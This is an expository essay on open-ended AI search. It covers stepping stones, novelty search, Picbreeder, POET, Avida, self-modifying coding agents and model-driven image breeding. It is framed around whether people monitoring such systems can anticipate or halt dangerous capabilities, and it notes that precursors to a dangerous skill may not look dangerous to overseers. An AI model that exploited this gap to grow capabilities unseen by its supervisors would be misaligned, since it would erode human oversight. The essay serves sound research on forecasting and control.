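# Stepping stones and foresight: can the capabilities of open-ended AI systems be anticipated, thresholded or halted?

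## What is an open-ended system, and what is a stepping stone?

An open-ended system is a process that keeps producing things that are new but still make sense to someone who has followed the earlier ones. Biological evolution is the standard natural example, and human technology also qualifies. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers programs that generate tasks, skills or designs with no final goal and build later ones out of earlier ones. Each product of such a system is an artifact, which may be a piece of code, a skill, an image, a simulated environment or an agent (a program that acts by itself to complete a task). A stepping stone is an artifact that served as the starting point for a later one.

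A stepping stone does not have to resemble what it leads to. In a 2015 book, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that a search aimed directly at an ambitious result can miss it, because the intermediate steps often don't look like progress. They argued that a search that collects whatever is new and interesting may find those steps. If Stanley and Lehman are right, the artifacts that lead to a dangerous capability may not look dangerous, or even relevant, to the people monitoring the system.

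### The shared loop

Open-ended algorithms differ considerably in their details, but most repeat the same short cycle around an archive, the stored collection of past artifacts.

The cycle begins when the algorithm picks a starting point from the archive, usually partly on merit and partly by chance. For example, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrite their own program code. An agent's odds of being picked as a parent rise with its test performance and fall with the number of working offspring it already has.

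Next, the algorithm varies the artifact it picked. Older systems mostly made small random changes. In newer ones, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads the old artifact and writes an altered version. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that searches for mathematical constructions among other things, a language model takes some of the better programs in the current population and "mutates" them into new candidates (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

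The algorithm then tests the new program by running it, the new agent by giving it a set of tasks, or the new environment by letting a learner attempt it.

After the trial, the algorithm decides whether the result is good or interesting enough to keep. In AlphaEvolve, a fixed piece of code gives each candidate a numerical score. Interest is harder to compute, and researchers now often leave that judgement to a language model as well. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a system that invents learning tasks and writes them as code. The system retrieves the most similar tasks from its archive and asks a model whether the new task is novel, surprising or otherwise worthwhile compared with them. The paper likens this to checking the literature before publishing an idea.

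Any artifact that passes is added to the archive, and the cycle repeats. The next round need not start from the newest or best artifact. A mediocre one can stay in the archive for many rounds and then prove to be the right starting point, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, their account of a self-modifying coding agent.

An artifact's lineage is the chain of stepping stones that led to it. Without lineages, a system can produce many novel artifacts but make no cumulative progress. *TerraLingua* (2026) tested this with language-model agents that leave written artifacts in a shared simulated world. In two conditions, the agents produced novel artifacts at a higher rate than in the basic condition, but those artifacts scored only 0.63 and 0.60 on a combined measure of complexity, against 0.68 in the basic condition. Based on these scores and the depth of the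 lineages, the paper attributes the extra novelty to noise. The complexity measure is rough (it combines vocabulary, sentence structure and compressibility), but the finding fits the logic of the loop, in which a new artifact matters to what comes later only if something builds on it.

In most machine learning, a developer chooses one score, such as the share of images that a program labels correctly, and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters to raise it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search. The score measures what the developer wants almost directly, whereas the rules that drive an open-ended search are closer to a guess about which conditions will produce something useful. Their example is evolution, which produced human intelligence even though it rewards organisms for surviving and reproducing, not for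 being intelligent.

A fixed score also gives outsiders a basis for prediction. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when a system learns from a fixed reward, one can at least expect high-reward behaviour to become more likely than low-reward behaviour, and that open-ended systems offer no such basis. The contrast is less clean in practice. AlphaEvolve, for example, keeps a population of past programs but also scores each one against a fixed measure.

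### A definition in terms of prediction

Researchers long used the word "open-ended" loosely. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition based on prediction. It requires an observer, which can be a person, an organisation or another program, that tries to predict a system's next artifacts from those seen so far.

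Suppose the system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer has some model of the system and uses it to predict a later artifact $X_T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over whatever is random in the process. The system is novel to this observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

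In words: freeze the observer's model at any time $t$. However badly the frozen model predicts some later artifact, there is another one further on that it predicts even worse. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Here the artifact stays the same and the history grows. An observer who has seen more of the earlier artifacts predicts this one with less error. A system is open-ended for an observer when both conditions hold. A small table with invented numbers shows the pattern:

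| Average prediction error | Artifact 4 | Artifact 5 | Artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model frozen after 1 artifact | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Model frozen after 2 artifacts | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Model frozen after 3 artifacts | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Errors grow toward the right, which is novelty, and shrink toward the bottom, which is learnability. (Novelty does not require growth at every single step, only that a larger error always lies somewhere ahead.)

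Hughes and colleagues use a research laboratory as an example. The artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student of the same field outside the lab. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still. But reading the earlier papers helps with each later one.

Their negative example is a noisy television, which is unpredictable but not open-ended. It shows why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. If the set shows only random static, with each frame an artifact, the observer can learn what static is like, and the model improves for a while. After that there is nothing left to learn, and every future frame is equally unpredictable, so novelty fails. If someone instead keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new channel, each switch may bring a surprise. But the channels are unrelated, so learnability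 fails because even a long history of them doesn't help the observer guess the next.

Because the definition depends on an observer, the same system can be open-ended for one and closed for another. An oracle that already knew perfect play in Go would find nothing new in any Go program. An average player can learn from a superhuman program only until its moves become too strange to follow. Open-endedness is therefore a poor gauge of danger, because a system that its supervisors can no longer understand stops being open-ended for them, strictly speaking, just when Hughes and colleagues would consider it unsafe.

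Whether a system is open-ended also depends on how long an observer watches it. A system may be open-ended over a month but exhausted after a year. The novelty of AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned in a simulated 3D world, began to level off after about a month of training.

Novelty implies that a forecast nobody updates will get worse without limit as the run goes on, while learnability implies that watching the system improves forecasts. Neither condition determines how much watching helps, or how early. What counts as an error also depends on which features of an artifact the observer chooses to predict. A supervisor might be very bad at guessing the next program line by line and still be fairly good at guessing whether it can break into a computer, so the unpredictability of a program's code does not show that its capabilities are unpredictable.

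In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent could meet this definition by producing novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much information about its environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended only if some agent can keep that quantity growing in proportion to time. A choice among ten slot machines is not open-ended because, however complicated the payoffs, the only useful information is which machine to play. Their definition is closer to what matters for safety, where the worry is growing capability rather than novelty. So far, though, their results cover only bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and these are very different from a language model writing software.

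### From artificial life to current systems

The idea began in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to work in that field in the 1990s. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* recounts how digital worlds such as Tierra, in which self-copying programs competed for memory, produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but new kinds gradually stopped appearing. Machine learning researchers took up the idea later, and in *Open-endedness* (2017), Stanley, Lehman and Soros presented it to a wider AI audience as a grand challenge for the field.

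Some open-ended agents write their own skills and store them in a skill library, an archive of reusable procedures in code or text. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, was the early model for these agents, and *SimSkill* (2026) applies the method to traffic simulation. Newer agents also maintain their libraries. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes one that learns when to extract, revise or discard a skill.

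Other systems generate training environments. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single language model both writes environments as executable code and learns to act in them. It also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward as designer is the gap between the learner's score with the hint and without it. An environment gives no reward if it is impossible or trivial, because the hint then makes no difference to the score. This steadily pushes the designer to produce tasks just beyond what the learner can manage alone. With a 30-billion-parameter model, *SPADE* beat the strongest method using a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks.

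Self-modifying coding agents apply the loop to themselves, so each artifact is a new version of the agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) adds a pool of failed tasks to the usual archive to give the agent better information about what to change. Such agents mostly change their scaffold, which Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) define in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* as the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around a language model. The underlying model stays frozen in both *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents*. Other programs, such as AlphaEvolve, search for discoveries. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in June 2026 and says it is building "open-ended, adaptive architectures".

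Open-endedness is a matter of degree. Sheth and colleagues place current AI on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents, with assistants that have a lasting memory somewhere in between. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external test. They reserve the term "open-ended" for self-improvement that also changes the test. This is stricter than the 2024 definition, under which AlphaGo, a program that trained only to win at Go, counts as open-ended for human experts. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that their results with self-modifying agents, which come from fixed tasks and finite benchmarks, do not yet establish unbounded improvement.

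Hughes and colleagues placed the foundation models of 2024 toward the static end of the continuum because these large, general-purpose models learn from a fixed body of data. As with the noisy television, an observer could learn the same data, and after that the model's output would not stay new indefinitely. They conceded that developers retrain models on fresh data and that a model can recombine ideas in its working context, and that either might make the system open-ended again. That possibility matters more now than it did then. According to Liu and colleagues, recent gains come increasingly from models that learn by acting in environments, and major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year on such environments. Many of these environments still form a fixed pool, which a learner can exhaust.

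Ecoffet and colleagues asked in 2020 whether anyone could constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They thought small changes at the start might have effects too complex to predict, but that there might still be regularities at a higher level. The people who run or regulate these systems need to know whether they can anticipate a dangerous skill before it appears, whether a threshold on environments, computing power or measured capability can detect it, and whether they can stop the run in time.

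## Why can aiming at an ambitious goal keep a search from reaching it?

A directed search scores candidates against an objective, a goal fixed in advance, and builds new ones from those that score best. This works well when each step toward the goal also raises the score. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) argues that the early steps toward an ambitious goal usually don't raise the score.

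### The argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An ambitious result lies at the end of a long chain of stepping stones, and each one has to exist before anyone can build the next.
2. Most of those stepping stones do not resemble the result.
3. A search with an objective keeps the candidates that come closest to the result and discards the others.
4. Nobody can fix this by rewarding the right stepping stones instead, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are.
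5. Therefore, a search that aims at an ambitious result will tend to discard the stepping stones it needs, and may never arrive. A search that keeps whatever is new or interesting is more likely to collect them, though nobody can choose where it will end up.

A GreaterWrong review of the book illustrates the second premise with the history of the computer. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, which came out of research on electricity and radio waves. Someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago would have had no reason to start with that research.

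The argument applies only to ambitious goals. "You can set modest objectives", Stanley said on the podcast The Knowledge Project, adding that much of society runs on ambitious ones. Andy Matuschak writes in his notes on the book that objectives often mislead once the goal is more than one stepping stone away from what already exists. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley describe a matter of degree, in which the score becomes a less informative guide as the objective becomes more ambitious. If "ambitious" only means "hard to reach by aiming", the argument is true by definition. An experiment can avoid this by grading the difficulty of its goals separately, before it compares one kind of search with another.

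A search can miss its goal when candidates that score better on the objective lead away from it, a problem researchers call deception. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the trap, so to get them out a person has to first push them further in, which looks like a step backwards.

Deception was a familiar problem long before the book, and researchers had standard remedies. Some algorithms keep their candidates varied so that they don't all converge on the same promising dead end. Others lead the search through a series of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley reply that the first kind still ultimately follows the objective and can fail if dead ends are common enough. The second kind needs a designer who already knows the stepping stones, but designers lack that knowledge when the goal is ambitious.

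### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley's own remedy was to drop the objective. Novelty search selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and gives no credit for getting closer to a goal. It measures how different a behaviour $x$ is by its sparseness, the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours seen so far:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

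Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$ among the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. A candidate whose sparseness exceeds a set minimum enters the archive, so the same behaviour scores lower if it appears again.

The researcher has to decide what counts as a behaviour and how to measure the distance between behaviours. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, a behaviour is the place where a simulated robot ends up, and the distance between two behaviours is the square of the physical distance between those places. Suppose $k$ is 3 (the numbers here are invented). A robot stops in a crowded corner, with its three nearest neighbours 1, 1 and 2 units away. Its sparseness is the average of 1, 1 and 4, which is 2. Another robot stops in an unexplored corridor, 10, 10 and 20 units from its nearest neighbours. Its sparseness is 200, so it becomes a parent even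 if it is further from the exit than the first robot.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search doesn't amount to trying everything. First, a huge number of different control programs produce the same few behaviours, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than programs. Second, they paired novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks by starting with very small ones and gradually adding parts, so simple behaviours tend to come first. For example, a two-legged robot is rewarded for falling over in a new way, but once the search has found the easy ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

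Lehman and Stanley tested this against an ordinary objective in two mazes. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit, and NEAT had to evolve a network that could steer it to the exit in a fixed time. In the objective-based runs, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the exit. Both mazes had dead ends that ran close to the exit, and in the harder one a robot had to pass through places with much lower scores to get out. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run, and ran NEAT with random selection as a control.

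In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, objective-based search in 3 and random selection in 4. Scoring closeness to the exit was thus no more useful than giving the search no guidance. In the easier maze, novelty search and objective-based search both succeeded every time, but objective-based search took about three times as many trials (56,334 on average against 18,274). Its success there fits the concession about modest goals. In a separate experiment with a two-legged robot, novelty search also produced longer walks than objective-based search.

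A commenter on the GreaterWrong review objected that a standard path-finding method would get through the maze more efficiently, given a good estimate of the remaining distance. But the algorithm was searching for a neural network that could drive the robot, not for a path on a known map, and the maze made failures in that search easy to see. The objection also depends on having a good estimate, and according to the argument, no one has one when the goal is ambitious.

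Novelty search also has limits. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2, which was not a significant difference. Without those walls, a robot could do something new just by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about navigating corridors.

Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. It still worked when Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's final position very coarsely, and when they recorded its whole route at 200 points. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, the success count fell to 11 of 40. Two robots in opposite parts of the maze then counted as the same if they were equally far from the exit, which hid useful stepping stones. So the method does depend on some human knowledge about the task,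 in this case a person's choice to record positions when the goal was to reach one.

### Picbreeder and the Skull

Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group ran at the University of Central Florida, was a less contrived case than the maze, which was built to be deceptive. Visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a small set, and NEAT produced the next generation from those. They could publish a result, and anyone else could then branch from it. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, counted more than 7,000 published images from over 140,000 generations. The site had no overall target. Individual users might form goals during a session, but long lineages often passed through many users with different motives, as Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017) note in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*.

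Each picture on Picbreeder is drawn by a small network of mathematical functions that takes a point's position and its distance from the centre and returns a shade. Almost all such networks with random parts draw something dull, yet users found butterflies, faces, a teapot and a penguin. In the lecture slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley recounts finding a car. Stanley started from an alien face that another user had evolved, hoping to get more alien faces, but over some generations the eyes moved down and became wheels. Someone looking for a car would not have picked the alien face, and Stanley would not have evolved it in the first place. According to the slides, most of the site's top images have a similar history.

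Stories like this don't show that aiming at the car would have failed. Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested that directly in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took six images that Picbreeder had already produced and made each one the target for the same algorithm, using the same kind of network and much of the same code. So if the algorithm failed, it wasn't because it couldn't draw the image.

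A formula replaced the human who chose the parents. It compared each candidate with the target on the shade of every point in a grid of 128 by 128 and on the change in shade between neighbouring points. If $c_i$ and $t_i$ are the values of one such feature in the candidate and the target, and there are $n$ features, the candidate's score is

$$f=1-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-e^{-5|c_i-t_i|}\right)\right)^2$$

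A perfect copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted anything above 0.75 as a success. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run, with a population of 150 images instead of Picbreeder's 15.

| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations when targeted (average of successes) | Generations on Picbreeder | Connections when targeted | Connections on Picbreeder |
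|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The Skull, one of the site's best-known images, first appeared after 74 generations, by way of images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. When the Skull was set as the target, the algorithm failed to reproduce it in 30,000 generations. Where the algorithm did reproduce an image, its network needed far more connections than the original. Woolley and Stanley think this is because the score rewards any small patch that looks more like the target, so the network accumulates patches and never finds the simple structure underneath. They expect such networks to be worse starting points for further evolution.

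On Picbreeder, a single user with no stated goal evolved the Eye in 12 generations. For about the first seven, the images look nothing like an eye, and the user picked them because they were appealing in their own right. In the one targeted run that succeeded, the intermediate images do look like the Eye. That run took 4,840 generations to get close enough, because it improved the likeness bit by bit and never passed through the dissimilar images that lead to the Eye quickly.

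One objection is that the formula measured likeness poorly. Woolley and Stanley tested this by giving the algorithm the correct network layout for the Simple image, leaving it to find only the strengths of five connections, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. This shows that the formula can guide a search, but the test used the easiest target and supplied most of the answer. Their main reply is that a better measure would have made things worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye don't look like an eye and would have scored even lower.

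This reply works against any score for visual resemblance to the finished picture, but it does not rule out every possible score. Rewarding left-right symmetry, for instance, might have preserved some ancestors of the Skull that would be rejected in a point-by-point comparison. However, someone would first have to know to reward symmetry, and according to the fourth premise, people don't know this sort of thing in advance.

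I find the choice of targets a more serious problem.

The 74 generations that led to the Skull are one successful lineage, picked out afterwards from everything the site produced. At 15 images per generation, Picbreeder's 140,000 generations come to about 2.1 million images. A single targeted run of 30,000 generations with 150 images each tried 4.5 million, which is about twice as many, not the 400 times as many that the generation counts suggest. The Skull was also not Picbreeder's goal. Woolley and Stanley accept that the algorithm found it once and has shown no tendency to find it again, but they answer that the site's real achievement is a steady supply of interesting images, whatever they are. The experiment is therefore good evidence that aiming at the Skull is a bad way to get it, but not that a search without a goal would reliably find it.

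The comparison also added a target and removed the human at the same time, and people may be better than a formula at spotting promising images. However, Woolley and Stanley report that users who arrive with a particular image in mind often find the site frustrating, and that re-evolving the Skull by hand is virtually impossible. All of this concerns evolutionary search. Researchers have since tried gradient descent on some of the same images and, in 2026, tried to replicate Picbreeder. Both efforts bear on how far the result extends.

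### Evidence from Avida and POET

An earlier experiment, which did not involve Stanley or Lehman, tested whether a complex result needs its intermediate steps. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Code that could perform certain logic functions got extra time. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks where they agree. It takes at least five uses of the one logic instruction available, more than any of the other eight functions, so the researchers could measure difficulty independently of how the runs turned out.

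Every population began with code that could copy itself but perform no logic functions. When all nine functions earned a reward, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 did, even though those populations produced more variants on average (about 21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). Lenski and colleagues then withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, testing 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, and at least once under every combination. This suggests that EQU's evolution depended on rewarding some simpler functions, but not any particular one.

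Some of the steps were also harmful when they happened. In the lineage the team studied most closely, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the code's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared too. Reversing a harmful mutation had the same effect in two other populations. A search that accepted only improvements could not have taken these routes.

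Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could evolve from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. The result supports Stanley and Lehman's claim that a search needs to keep intermediate steps for their own sake, since EQU did not evolve when it was the only function rewarded. But it also weakens their argument, because the researchers chose the intermediate rewards themselves, and the rewarded functions were plainly related to EQU. People who understand a domain can sometimes identify useful stepping stones in advance, and in this case the list did not have to be complete.

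POET, a later system, generates its own intermediate steps. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a separate agent on each one. Stanley co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent test. POET starts with flat ground and makes new courses by altering existing ones, keeping only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current agents. It periodically tries each agent on the other courses. If an agent does better on another course than that course's current agent, it replaces it, which the paper calls transfer.

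Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, with five runs per course. A solution required a score of 230, and the best of the 25 runs reached 39.6. The agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still, because they lost 100 points if they fell. This is a small-scale case of deception, because attempting a jump lowers an agent's score until it can land the jump.

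For a fairer comparison, the researchers also trained agents on a planned curriculum of courses that got steadily harder and closer to a chosen target. They sorted the targets into three grades of difficulty by gap width, stump height and roughness. The curriculum often reached targets in the lowest grade but fell short in the upper two, as one would expect if planning works for modest goals and fails for ambitious ones. POET itself solved no course in the top grade when the researchers switched off transfer.

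One lineage shows why transfer helped. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without standing up fully. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then moved that copy back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 after more training. The shuffling agent reached 309 with the same amount of training. Training on stumps led to better walking on flat ground, but a designer interested only in flat ground would have had no reason to include them.

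The POET experiment has the same weakness as the Picbreeder experiment, because its targets were courses POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching any target chosen beforehand. They gave the curriculum as much training as POET had spent on the successful line of ancestors, but less than it had spent on the whole run, which included many other courses. POET also still uses objectives, since its agents train to raise an ordinary score within each course. It leaves open which courses to try and which agent will turn out to be useful on them.

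In these spaces of drawings, short programs and simulated robots, closeness to the final goal was a poor guide to what a search should keep. None of the researchers asked anyone to forecast which artifacts would come next, or when. Forecasting is a different task from searching, because an observer can misjudge a stepping stone and still see what it leads to, while a search that discards one loses it.

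## Does the argument hold for AI systems that are trained toward goals?

Most of today's AI systems learn by gradient descent. For every connection in a neural network, the method computes whether making it slightly stronger or weaker would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the connections a little accordingly, and repeats. This is a search with an objective, namely reducing the error, so if Stanley and Lehman's argument applied to every such search, gradient descent should have trouble with the Picbreeder images too.

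### Gradient descent reproduces the Skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used training to reproduce the Skull, an image that users had evolved on Picbreeder. They took the layout of the evolved network, gave its connections new random strengths and trained it to produce the right colour at every point. The result looks identical to the original. Woolley and Stanley had set an evolutionary algorithm the same target, but it never reproduced the image.

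Gradient descent used far more information than the evolutionary algorithm. The evolutionary algorithm changed the network at random and got one score for the whole picture, while gradient descent calculated an error for every point and traced it back to every connection. Kumar and colleagues also rearranged the evolved network into regular layers before applying gradient descent, which failed when they used the original, irregular wiring. So at least part of what seemed to be a general drawback of training toward a goal was a weakness of one search method.

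Still, the network was only copying the Skull, which Picbreeder's users had already found. Researchers couldn't train a network this way to produce a result that doesn't exist yet, because they would have no finished copy to train it on.

Kumar and colleagues, who include Stanley and Lehman, were more interested in what happens inside the two networks. They drew a separate picture for each artificial neuron, showing its activity at each point in the image. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures become symmetric in the early layers and mostly stay that way, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the pictures aren't symmetric until the final layer. The researchers also varied one connection at a time and found that, in the Picbreeder network, one connection opens the Skull's mouth and another makes it wink, while in the copy such changes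 only distort the picture.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles a single regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. In the opposite, a unified factored representation, each regularity is stored once and independent features are kept separate. They attribute the difference to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the Skull's lineage long before anything that looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. The copy was trained by gradient descent directly on the finished picture and learned the two sides separately.

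This shifts the argument from whether a search reaches its goal to how useful the result is afterwards. Kumar and colleagues expect a fractured network to be poor at generalising where data are scarce, at producing variations on what it has learned, and at building on that learning in later training. They worry most about the frontier of knowledge, where data are always scarce.

Their evidence from large language models is weak. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it used a separate procedure for each set of objects. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that more training data may have hidden the fracture without repairing it. That is possible, since the copied Skull shows that a disorderly network can produce a perfect output, but it also means that good performance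 alone can't count against their hypothesis.

Small networks allow a more direct test. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained networks to change one part of an image, such as opening the Skull's mouth, then trained them back again, for 30 cycles. The rest of the face stayed intact in the Picbreeder network but gradually deteriorated in networks that had learned the Skull by gradient descent. However, the Picbreeder network also forgot heavily when the target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the Skull. The main targets were made by varying the Picbreeder networks themselves, which favours those networks, although the advantage held for two targets made with an image-editing model.

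It is less clear that the objective causes the disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and trained new connection strengths by gradient descent. Some of the symmetric internal patterns came back. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed from image to image.

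Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. They added a helper network that learns to compress the main network's internal patterns, and they rewarded the main network for making those patterns regular enough to compress. A network trained this way to draw Picbreeder's butterfly had visibly more orderly internal patterns. On an arithmetic task, a network with this addition generalised after less than a tenth of the training that a standard method required. The paper, which Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote, concludes that good representations may not require an open-ended search. But the idea of rewarding regularity came from studying Picbreeder's networks, so in this case an undirected search provided the stepping stone to a better objective.

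### AI models in place of Picbreeder's users

Another way to test the argument is to keep the open-ended search but replace the human users with a model. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and had a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, make the users' choices. They mainly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

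In each session, an agent saw up to 100 images from a shared archive, including the top-rated and the newest, and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then bred images for 20 generations, choosing parents from 15 candidates in each, and published one image. Separate copies of the model rated images in the archive from 1 to 5. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers ran each setting six times.

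They compared the results with the human archive on four measures. Semantic recall measures how closely the images come to depicting 1,824 common objects. Visual coverage measures how widely the images spread out when another model places similar ones close together. Semantic coverage does the same for one-sentence captions of the images. Tree balance tends to be low when agents keep branching from the same few images.

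| Setting | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (one earlier turn in memory) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| A quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Ten earlier turns in memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
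| All choices random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

With the default settings, the agents made more recognisable images than a program that chose everything at random, but their archives were hardly more varied and included dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone. Making some choices at random increased variety, but too many random choices made the images harder to recognise. Agents with no memory published many duplicates. Remembering one turn helped a lot, but remembering ten made both recall and visual coverage worse than with no memory. Variety recovered when agents could see their whole session, but Earle and colleagues had also told those agents to publish something new, so memory may not be the reason.

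When agents had ten turns of memory, several runs filled up with near-photorealistic pictures of a soda can seen from above. The project's web page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, replays one of these runs. Can lids with titles such as "Pop Top" took every place on its leaderboard, each with a perfect rating of 5. Earle and colleagues suspect that agents with longer memories settle on a goal of their own and keep reinforcing it. The ratings probably contributed, because agents saw the top-rated images whenever they chose what to branch from.

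The agents' instructions also included a goal, to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". An image of a can lid meets this goal very well. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the study, says the agents had no explicit definition of progress, which isn't quite accurate.

The best results came from giving agents short personality descriptions, such as a preference for images that evoke campfire smoke. With 1,000 of these, the agents' archive scored slightly higher than the human one on semantic coverage. However, noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person made up 10 to 20 percent of archives made this way and probably inflated the score. Human lineages also made larger leaps. One human-bred car descends from a face, an eye and a frog, while one bred by agents descends from an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and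 a hood ornament. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The experiment can't settle whether aiming at a particular image is a mistake, because it didn't include a search that did so and there is only one human archive to compare with. It does show that removing the target isn't enough to get the variety of the original Picbreeder, since the result also depends on who or what judges the images.

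### Goals that AI systems have reached

Some systems combine an archive with an explicit goal. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program, asks a language model to write small pieces of code and scores each one by how well it helps solve a mathematical problem. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes the method. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, called its results the first discoveries in open mathematical problems made with large language models. The system uses the scores to choose which programs survive, but it keeps more than the single best one. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes an implementation in which several groups of programs evolve separately so that they don't all get stuck on the same idea. The system periodically empties the worst groups and refills them from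 the survivors.

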